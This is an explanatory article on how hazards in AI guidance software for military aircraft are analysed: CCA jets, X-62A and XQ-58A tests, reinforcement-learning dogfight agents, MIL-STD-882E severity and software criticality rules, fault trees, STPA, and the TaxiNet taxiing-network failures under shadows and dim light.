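# Safety and failure-mode analysis for AI guidance systems in military aircraft

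## What AI guidance systems do and what safety means for them

An AI guidance system is software, at least partly learned from data or simulation, that decides or estimates where and how an aircraft flies. Autopilots have flown military aircraft for decades using rules written by engineers, but in the newer systems some of the behaviour comes from training. The US Air Force has let such software fly modified F-16s with a pilot on board, and it is now buying uncrewed jets flown by what the industry calls an "AI pilot".

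Performance testing measures how well an AI guidance system does its task under chosen conditions. Safety assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that risk is acceptably low across all the conditions the system is meant to handle, including those nobody has tested.

A handful of American aircraft supply most of the public evidence:

- The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School, which, according to The Air Current, gained the computing power to run machine-learning models in 2022.
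- The VENOM F-16s are fighters that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, fitted with extra hardware and software so that AI agents can fly them while a pilot watches from the cockpit.
- The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet from the manufacturer Kratos that the US military uses for experiments.
- The YFQ-42A is General Atomics' prototype for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which uncrewed jets will fly with crewed fighters.
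- The YFQ-44A is Anduril's prototype for the same programme.

The Air Force ordered production of both CCA types in June 2026, along with mission autonomy software for them (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

### From an order to a control surface

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, in flight. The pilot gave broad instructions, and software on the jet turned them into manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the details of the software, but enough is public about how these jets work to describe how one would carry out an order. Suppose the order is to intercept an aircraft to the north.

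The order goes first to the mission autonomy, the software often called the AI pilot. It uses the order, the jet's position and the best estimate of the other aircraft's position to pick a manoeuvre, such as a climbing left turn. It then passes that manoeuvre to the flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot and handles the basics of flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes this division for the YFQ-42A. The flight autonomy calculates how far each control surface must move and how much thrust the engine must produce to make the turn, given the jet's speed, weight and balance.

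The flight autonomy uses measurements of airspeed, attitude and height to correct the turn as it happens. The mission autonomy uses radar or infrared sensors to follow the other aircraft, and may choose a different manoeuvre in response, which forms an outer feedback loop. The X-62A has flown a version of this outer loop. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported that it used infrared data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38 trainer.

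Different companies write the two layers. Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, supplies mission autonomy for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A. Both companies follow a government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that mission software can move from one airframe to another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this mainly as a way to avoid dependence on a single vendor. Dividing the work also affects safety, because the people who know how the software picks a manoeuvre may work for a different firm from the people who know the airframe's limits. A fault in either layer can cause the loss of the aircraft. When a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, the Air Force and General Atomics traced the cause to the autopilot, which is part of the flight autonomy.

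### Where the learned parts sit

Systems called "AI pilots" vary in how much of their software is learned. Teams entering DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated F-16 dogfighting contest, proposed systems ranging from hand-written rules to end-to-end machine learning.

A learned component can be a manoeuvre policy, which takes in the current situation and outputs the next action, or a planner, which chooses among tasks, routes or other policies. It can also process sensor data, as when a neural network estimates position or height from a camera image. Such a network never issues a command, but ordinary code acts on its estimate and cannot detect an error in it unless designers add an independent check.

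Systems also differ in how close the learned part comes to the control surfaces. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes an entry whose networks set aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs, but those inputs went into the F-16's flight control system, as a human pilot's would. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) goes a layer lower, though only in simulation. Its flight controller is a neural network that commands the deflection angles, while a separate combat strategy sets the attitude it should reach.

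The real F-16s still have much conventional code around the learned part. The X-62A kept its older "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits while the AI flies. Taylor (2026) reported in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that the VENOM kit connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the F-16's core software, and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

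### How a learned policy comes about

Most of the air-combat agents are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in a simulator and receives a number called a reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* credits its X-62A agent to this method. Pope and colleagues, most of them then at Lockheed Martin, describe the method in unusual detail. Their agent came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

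Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gave the agent the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, along with values such as its own fuel load, all without sensor noise. The agent responded with its four control inputs. It had three lower-level networks, each trained for a style of fighting. One was trained to reach a secure position behind the opponent, and the other two were trained to get shots. Ten times a second, a fourth network selected which of the three would fly the aircraft.

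The contest's scoring was too sparse for an agent to learn from. An aircraft scored only while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the scoring aircraft's nose, and an untrained agent might never reach that position. With advice from fighter pilots, Pope and colleagues added rewards for getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalties for overshooting or letting the opponent take aim.

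Such a formula can discourage an agent from flying too low without preventing it. Any aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet lost the match. To keep the agent well above that floor, the team subtracted a penalty that works out at almost nothing at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 points at 1,200 feet. But the selecting network could also earn up to 5 points per step for having the opponent in its sights, so a step spent aiming at the opponent while flying at 1,200 feet could still come out about one point ahead. Each lower network had already learned to avoid the floor, but the team found that the selecting network needed the penalty too, because it might otherwise learn to switch between them in ways that took the aircraft too low.

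The algorithm, called soft actor-critic, looks for the policy π with the highest expected total of

r_t + α·H(π(·|s_t))

over the course of a fight. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and H is the entropy of the policy in state s_t, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. The constant α sets how much that variety is worth. Without some such bonus an agent tends to settle on the first tactic that pays. The calculation also discounts the future, by 1 per cent per step. At 50 steps a second, a reward five seconds away therefore counts for about 8 per cent of an immediate one.

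The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents, then against harder ones, including earlier versions of itself. The system scheduled more matches against opponents the agent kept losing to. Each lower network took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the network that selects among them took up to a week.

People wrote the simulator and the rewards and chose the opponents and starting positions, but nobody wrote down what the agent would do when, for example, the opponent is high on the left and descending. The weights of its networks, the lower three of which have 12,288 units each, determine its responses, and no single weight represents a particular rule. An engineer can find the response to any one situation by running the network on it, but position, speed and attitude vary continuously, so no finite set of runs can cover every situation. During development, a former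 pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

When the same network ran on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs for identical inputs differed by about one part in a million. Over thousands of steps, this sometimes turned a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected rounding in the hardware, and dealt with it by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places.

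A simulator is also only a model of an aircraft. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called it critical to fly trained agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

### The vocabulary of safety

The American military's safety terms come from the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or harm to the environment. For example, if an aircraft is descending in cloud while its software overestimates its height by 500 feet, that condition is a hazard, and a resulting collision with a hill is a mishap.

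Severity is the size of the possible consequences. The standard divides it into four categories, from catastrophic to negligible. A catastrophic mishap is one that could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. The loss of an uncrewed jet worth that much is therefore in the same category as a death, even if no one is hurt. Probability is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, on a scale from frequent to improbable. A further level covers hazards that designers have removed altogether, and warnings and training do not count as removal. Risk is the combination of severity and probability.

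The standard does not define failure. In ordinary engineering use, a component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires, which leaves out cases where the specification itself is wrong or incomplete. The standard's definition of a safety-critical function covers both "failure to operate" and "incorrect operation". In learned software, incorrect operation is often harder to recognise, because a network nearly always gives a plausible output.

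The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm. No aircraft is completely free of them, so engineers aim for acceptable risk within the limits of military usefulness, time and cost. Safety is easily confused with three related qualities. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification requires. Mission effectiveness is whether the system accomplishes its military task. Security is protection against deliberate interference, such as a false navigation signal or tampering with training data.

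Suppose an uncrewed jet's mission autonomy commands a low pass along a valley, and the flight autonomy follows the command exactly. The terrain map omits a new mast, and the jet hits it and crashes. Every component met its specification, so a reliability engineer may have no failure to record. The crash is still a mishap, and the hazard existed as soon as the map went out of date.

A second jet turns for home soon after take-off on every mission and lands undamaged. The aircraft itself is safe, but it is useless. Whether it is reliable depends on why it turns back. A sensor that keeps dropping out is a reliability problem, but an over-cautious monitor may be working as designed. Real systems face a similar trade-off, since designers can nearly always make a system somewhat safer by having it give up sooner. This is why the standard ties acceptable risk to effectiveness. If a crewed fighter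 was counting on the jet for protection, the early return also shifts danger to the fighter's crew.

The third jet is shot down. Because a mishap has to be unintentional, this would normally count as a combat loss, not a safety failure. The reason the jet came within range may still matter. If a bad position estimate took it over an air-defence site, that error was a hazard that could as easily have ended in a collision. If the enemy caused the error by faking satellite signals, a security weakness had a safety consequence.

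### Who can be hurt when nobody is on board

Removing the pilot from an aircraft still leaves other people at risk. Department of Defense rules in the same standard require analysts to consider effects on personnel, infrastructure, defence systems, the public and the environment over a system's whole life. For an uncrewed jet, analysts must therefore consider first the people on the ground under its route and around its airfield, including the crews who fuel and arm it, and then the people in other aircraft, including civil aircraft.

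The Air Force intends CCAs to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35A, Air Force Times reported. The person most often near the uncrewed jet will therefore be a pilot who depends on it to keep its distance and turn when expected. A manoeuvre that would be harmless if the jet were flying alone can create a collision hazard in formation.

The 2012 text of the standard did not mention people whom an armed aircraft wrongly strikes. The Pentagon added them in September 2023 through an amendment called Change 1, described in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). Change 1 defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, resulting from military operations during hostilities. It lists reducing this harm among the requirements that a programme may have to identify and document. The policy behind the change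 called for safety reviews to cover design features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. The amendments that Hales lists do not change the definition of a mishap, a term reserved for unintentional events. A weapon that lands exactly where the operator aimed it, on people whom a sensor had misidentified, causes civilian harm under the new definition but does not clearly count as a mishap.

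## How hazards are analysed before flight

Before an aircraft flies, engineers try to list the hazards it could create and work out how each could arise. Most of their methods are older than learned software and suit parts that break. An invented example shows how well four of these methods work on a neural network.

An uncrewed jet lands itself using a forward-facing camera and a neural network that estimates the jet's height above the runway from each image. When the estimate falls to 40 feet, the landing software, which is ordinary code, begins the flare, raising the nose and cutting the thrust to soften the touchdown. At 130 knots on a normal 3-degree approach, the jet sinks about 11.5 feet a second, so a flare at 40 feet begins about 3.5 seconds before the wheels would otherwise hit the ground.

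The jet also has a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground by timing a radio echo. If its reading differs from the jet's other height measurement by more than 10 feet, a monitor makes the jet climb away and try again.

In one scenario, reflections from a wet runway cause the network to overestimate the jet's height by 25 feet. The landing software then starts the flare when the jet is actually at 15 feet, 1.3 seconds from the ground. Unless the monitor intervenes, the impact wrecks the jet.

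### Starting from functions or from parts

A functional hazard assessment begins with what the aircraft has to do, often before anyone has chosen the parts. Analysts go through the functions, list the ways each could go wrong and rate the effect. For the function "give the height above the runway during landing", part of the table might read:

| How the function goes wrong | Effect on the landing | Severity |
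|---|---|---|
| No height | Jet climbs away and tries again | Negligible, if it has the fuel |
| Height too low, no warning | Jet flares early, loses speed and drops onto the runway | Catastrophic |
| Height too great, no warning | Jet flares late and strikes the runway | Catastrophic |

This method works fairly well for learned components, because the table would be the same whether a radar or a neural network supplied the height. It shows how much an error would matter, though not what could cause one. The method is harder to apply to a function such as "choose a manoeuvre", because experienced pilots may disagree about which manoeuvre is right, leaving the analyst without a clear list of possible errors.

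Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. For each part, analysts write down how it can fail, why, what happens to the aircraft and how anyone would notice. Three rows for the landing system might be:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the jet | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image freezes | Loose connector | Estimate stops falling, so no flare | Image counter stops |
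| Radar altimeter | No reading | Damaged antenna | No cross-check, so jet climbs away | Self-test |
| Height network | Plausible height, but too great | Wet runway, or anything else that misleads it | Late flare | Disagreement with the radar |

Engineers can fill in the camera and radar rows from experience, since they know how connectors and antennas fail. The network's row includes "anything else that misleads it" because nobody has a complete list. An analyst who needs more detail about a gearbox can divide it into gears and bearings and write a row for each. Dividing the network into layers does not help in the same way, because no layer has a specified function that it could fail to perform. A memory fault that corrupts one of the network's weights could have its own row, but that row would not cover the wet-runway failure, which occurs with every weight exactly as training left it.

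FMEA normally considers failures one at a time. The late flare happens only if the network makes an error and the monitor misses it, and a fault tree is better for analysing such combinations.

### The fault tree and its arithmetic

To draw a fault tree, analysts start from the event they want to avoid and work backwards. An AND gate means that everything beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing is enough. A complete tree for the crash would have an OR gate at the top, with branches for engine failure, jammed controls and so on. The branch for the height error is short:

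```
Jet flares late and hits the runway
  |
 AND
  |-- Network's height is much too great     1 in 1,000 landings
  |-- Radar cross-check misses the error     1 in 100 such errors
```

If the two events are independent, the analyst multiplies them:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the network's large errors happen in conditions that also defeat the cross-check, while the radar still misses 1 in 100 of the rest. The probability per landing becomes

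1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 1.1 in 10,000, which is eleven times worse. For 500 jets that each land 100 times a year, it is the difference between a crash every two years and more than five crashes a year. A better radar would barely help. Even if it caught every error outside the shared tenth, the probability would only fall to 1 in 10,000.

The camera and radar can share errors that neither system's designer would notice. For example, engineers might train the network on images from past landings, each labelled with the radar altimeter's reading. If the ground dips 25 feet just short of one runway, the radar measures to the bottom of the dip and reads 25 feet too high, and the network learns the same error from the labels. The two heights then agree, so the monitor does not respond.

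The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also less reliable than it looks. A connector's failure rate is how often similar connectors come loose, which engineers can measure over years of service. The network is deterministic, so the same image on the same hardware always produces the same height, right or wrong. Its "failure rate" is therefore how often the jet encounters images that the network gets wrong, which depends on where the jet flies.

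Suppose the network makes a large error on 1 in 50 wet landings and never on a dry runway. At a desert base where 5 per cent of landings are wet, the error rate is 1 in 1,000 landings. If the squadron moves to a coastal base where half are wet, the rate becomes 1 in 100. Every result further up the fault tree gets ten times worse, although nobody has changed the software and nothing has worn out.

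### STPA and unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not any part has failed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out four steps:

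1. Agree which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each one.

In the third step, analysts consider what happens if a command is missing, if it comes when it should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the flare command, that gives:

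| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | Landing software does not start the flare before touchdown |
| Given when it should not be | Landing software starts the flare after the monitor has ordered a climb |
| Wrong time | Landing software starts the flare when the jet is already below 20 feet |
| Wrong duration | Landing software ends the flare before the wheels touch |

The analysts then ask why the flare might start below 20 feet. The wet runway and the dip are two possible scenarios. In another, the estimate is accurate but arrives two seconds late because the computer is busy, and the jet has by then sunk another 23 feet, to a height of 17 feet. For the row about a flare after a climb order, they ask whether the landing software is notified when the monitor intervenes. Each scenario can lead to a design requirement. For the dip, the requirement might be that the monitor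 also compares the estimate with a height calculated from satellite navigation and the surveyed runway elevation.

STPA is most useful when each part works as intended but the parts together are dangerous. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous jet, such as the Navy's X-47B, landing on a carrier.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) might have no row for the following sequence of events, because no part fails. A jet's software has a rule to abort a landing at once if the crosswind is too strong. It has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it infers the crosswind from how far the jet is slipping sideways at altitude. It aborts the landing, although fuel is low. The remote operator has a report that the surface wind is fine, and the display does not show that crosswind caused the abort. Requesting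 another landing seems sensible, so the operator does not use the command that would force the jet to land. The jet then aborts the second landing too, with less fuel left.

STPA has its own difficulty with learned components. To explain an unsafe command, analysts normally describe the controller's decision rule and its model of the situation. They can do this for the carrier jet because somebody wrote the crosswind rule. A network trained to fly has no written rule to inspect, so an analyst may be able to describe an unsafe command but not explain it. STPA also doesn't estimate probability or severity. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a team can derive a risk assessment from the results, but this takes extra work.

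### When nothing is broken

The road-vehicle industry has a separate standard for outputs that are wrong although nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification or limits in the technology's performance. The height network has a performance insufficiency on wet runways. In the standard's terms, the rain is a triggering condition because it turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

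Engineers following ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through analysis and by driving vehicles in varied conditions. For the landing jet, analysts using this approach would fill in the awkward FMEA row with conditions outside the network, such as wet tarmac, snow, low sun, fresh paint and sloping ground, and test each one, rather than look for a cause inside the network.

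The idea fits learned aircraft software well, but it does not provide the missing failure rate. The team would still need to know how often each listed condition occurs, and would have no figure for conditions not on the list. Carmakers can collect a great deal of data from ordinary driving, but an air force has far fewer landings to learn from and cannot sample the conditions of a future war.

### How much work MIL-STD-882E requires

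Once analysts have found a hazard, American military programmes rate it under MIL-STD-882E, and the edition that includes Change 1 is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A joint working group has been considering whether to revise the standard further or replace it with a civilian one. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that technical specialists had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new version, 882F, would follow if the group recommended one and a Pentagon standards council approved it. An Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May still refers to 882E.

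The 2012 text combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability to give a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

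A critical mishap is one that could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do serious but reversible environmental damage or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Anything worse is catastrophic. The probability levels apply to the life of one item or of a whole fleet, not to a single flight. For a fleet, "occasional" means the mishap will occur several times, and "probable" means it will occur frequently.

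This makes the fault-tree result look less reassuring. Over ten years, the 500 jets would make 500,000 landings. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the fleet would lose five jets, which counts as "occasional". At the worse rate, it would lose more than 50, which counts as "probable". Both are High risks if each loss is catastrophic.

For software, however, the standard does not let a programme rely on such numbers. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. In place of probability it uses a software control category, which reflects how much authority the software has and whether anything else could stop it in time. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

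| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
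| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing required. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. A programme that does not finish the work for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

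The height network would be in category 1 without the radar monitor and category 2 with it. Because a crash would be catastrophic, the index is 1 either way, so the monitor makes the jet safer without reducing the assurance work required. To reach index 2, the designers would need several independent safeguards, and the shared error over the dip is a reason to doubt whether the radar is independent.

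The category and the index don't depend on how the software was produced, so a network and a hand-written formula with the same authority get the same index and the same list of tasks. Reading the formula's code is a good way to find out what it will do. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a reviewer could confirm that every line is correct without learning how the network handles wet runways. Testing is still useful for a network, but code analysis, which separates the top level from the next, contributes much less. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, similarly describes current safety requirements for Army equipment as "likely not adapted" to AI-enabled systems. Civil aviation's own software standards have much the same problem.

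### The price of an uncrewed jet

Under the 2012 text, a loss of $10 million or more makes a mishap catastrophic, so the price of an uncrewed jet can change its safety requirements. If a crash on an empty range hurts nobody, losing a $25 million jet is catastrophic, but losing an $8 million jet is only critical. If the probability of such a crash is remote, the risk is Serious for the $25 million jet and Medium for the $8 million one.

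The same thing happens with the software. In control category 2, the expensive jet's software has index 1 and the cheap jet's has index 2, so the cheap jet's programme can skip analysing the code even if both jets run identical software. This is reasonable if only the aircraft is at stake, because an air force that buys cheap jets because it expects to lose some has less reason to spend heavily on preventing each loss.

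The standard's definition of monetary loss also includes damage to facilities and cleanup costs, so the loss of an $8 million jet and the $3 million hangar it hits would pass the $10 million threshold for a catastrophic mishap. A hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic whatever the jet costs. This will often apply to a landing system, because crews and other aircraft are near the runway. Programmes can replace these default definitions if they get formal approval.

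### Hazard analyses of real projects

In July 2023, machine-learning agents flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie. Bowers and Thomas call this the first flight test of such agents on an uncrewed aircraft in the US military's largest size class. The agents learned in simulation through reinforcement learning, and in flight they sent the aircraft commands for roll rate, throttle and load factor (how many g to pull). The agents and the aircraft came from completely separate programmes.

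The test team already had several safeguards. The aircraft clipped each command to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or height went outside set limits. The agent could also disable itself, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. After the usual airworthiness and safety reviews, the team spent eleven days on STPA, including training in the method. It assumed that the networks could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards would be enough.

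The limiters on the agent's commands checked each command separately, so two commands could each be within limits but unsafe together. They also did not account for earlier commands, so the agent could make the aircraft oscillate more and more widely without exceeding a limit. The speed and height limits for disabling the agent were hard to change, and testers could test them only by flying to the real limits.

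The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode being on did not always mean that the agent was in control. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion about who was flying could have been catastrophic. The analysis also found new risks in the scripted manoeuvre that was supposed to put the aircraft into a safe state before the pilot took over.

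The Department of Defense guidebook credits the exercise with finding 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Because the normal reviews had already taken place, this is good evidence that they missed things. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team spent the same eleven days on an FMEA. Some of the benefit may have come from putting pilots, operators and engineers in a room together for that long.

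The changes were to procedures, which MIL-STD-882E places in its least effective group of remedies, along with warning signs and training. The standard ranks designing the hazard out as most effective, and advises against relying on the last group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. By the time of the analysis, the XQ-58A team could no longer change the system's design, and Bowers and Thomas describe some of the fixes as "band-aids". They recommend doing STPA during design.

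In an Air Force Research Laboratory project, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test called Have Leash before anyone had built the system (*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, 2022). A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader, while separate software prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a virtual boundary. A safety pilot would be on board.

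The analysis showed that someone changing the boundary in flight could put it so close to the aircraft that no manoeuvre would avoid crossing it. The team therefore added a requirement to check a new boundary before sending it to the safety software. The team also found that the design needed to give the crew more feedback. Both changes were made to a diagram, which cost far less than changing an aircraft. However, a hypothetical test cannot show which hazards the analysts missed.

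### Hazards that nobody imagines

A common objection to all of these methods is that analysts find only the hazards they can imagine. If nobody on the team thinks of a dip before the runway, the FMEA will omit it and the fault tree will treat the radar and the network as independent, yet the tables can still look complete. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges a version of this problem in STPA, warning that the quality of the results can vary widely depending on the analysts' skill and which experts take part.

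Structured methods help people think of more hazards. The four types of unsafe control action make a team consider a late flare and a missing flare separately, even if only one had come to mind. The XQ-58A team assumed that the agents could do anything, so it did not have to imagine why a network might give a bad command. It only had to consider the three possible commands.

Hazards are harder to analyse in mission autonomy than in lower-level control software, because whether a choice of task or route is dangerous depends on the weather, other aircraft, fuel, the terrain and what the crewed pilots expect. Analysts can treat the software as a black box, but they still have to think of the situations in which its choices would do harm. MIL-STD-882E allows for the situations they will miss by requiring programme offices to keep hazard records up to date throughout an aircraft's service life.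 When a mishap report or a user complaint reveals a new hazard, the office must assess it and get the risk formally accepted.

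## How AI guidance goes wrong

The XQ-58A team assumed that its agents could give any command at any time. That assumption is a sound basis for designing safeguards, but to find faults before the first flight, engineers also need to know where to look. Learned flight software goes wrong in several recurring ways, most of which involve no broken part. The best-documented case is a research prototype that steered a simulated aircraft along a runway, while real losses are usually explained in a sentence or two, if at all.

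### Differences between the simulator and the aircraft

A policy trained in simulation learns what works in the simulator and doesn't learn to allow for anything the simulator omits. Suppose a simulated fighter stops rolling the instant the agent commands it to, while the real one keeps rolling at 180 degrees a second for another fifth of a second. The real jet overshoots the intended bank angle by 36 degrees. The agent corrects, overshoots the other way and may start rocking from side to side, although it never did so in simulation. Measurements can also differ between the simulator and the real aircraft. For example, the AlphaDogfight agent trained on noise-free values for both aircraft, which no real fighter has for its opponent.

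If a neural network is trained and tested in the same simulator, the tests will not show how it handles conditions the simulator cannot draw. There is a small example in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, in which Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the flight simulator X-Plane to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent, so they left out the lower settings. A network trained on those images would see dry weather and heavier rain but never drizzle.

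Models of motion also leave things out. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses two equations to update the aircraft's position at each time step Δt:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here p is the distance from the centreline, θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway, v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The equations do not include tyre grip, wind or steering delay, so a proof based on them may not hold for an aircraft whose nosewheel slips on a wet surface.

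Engineers can find such differences early by giving the real aircraft and the simulator the same commands and comparing the recordings. They can also vary the simulated weight, delays and sensor noise to see whether the policy still works. Varying the simulator takes little effort, but it tests only the quantities that engineers think to vary.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training has shaped its answers to familiar inputs but may have had little influence on its answers to unfamiliar ones.

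TaxiNet takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway direction. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images it was trained on, so that they would not know in advance where the gaps might be. The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line, and it then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. They chose starting positions from which this was always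 possible.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2 per cent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent of runs. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its centre and edge markings.

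Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network several times, using the same number of images as Boeing had:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

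The early-morning failures disappeared with the broader samples, which suggests that Boeing's images had covered too little of the day. The crossing was harder to fix. When training gave it extra weight, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than with the broader samples. Separately, the team further trained the network that had scored 82 per cent, using 20 per cent more images, all from the crossing. Its score fell to 73 per cent, which shows why a team that patches one known gap has to test everything again.

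These percentages are weak evidence about any aircraft in service. TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. The search method is more widely useful. When the team let an algorithm steer the tests towards failures, about 79 per cent of its samples were between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, although the team had given it no information about the crossing. Such a search can find bad combinations of the conditions it varies, but this one could not have found a problem with snow or a parked truck because the tests included neither.

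### Confident errors in perception

TaxiNet's network outputs two numbers, with nothing to show whether they are right. It can also be wrong in conditions that seem easy. On cloudless days it did very well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 p.m., even though the runway was bright and clear.

The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they reran the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations. They then repeated the failed runs from their earlier tests, replacing the network's position estimates with the aircraft's true position. Every run met the requirement, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

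The controller carries such an error straight into the aircraft's path. The version in the 2021 verification study sets the steering angle, in degrees, with the formula

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Suppose the network's estimate of p is always 3 metres too far to the right. The controller steers left until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 3 metres left of the centreline, twice the deviation Boeing allowed. A monitor that checked only the network's estimate would detect no error.

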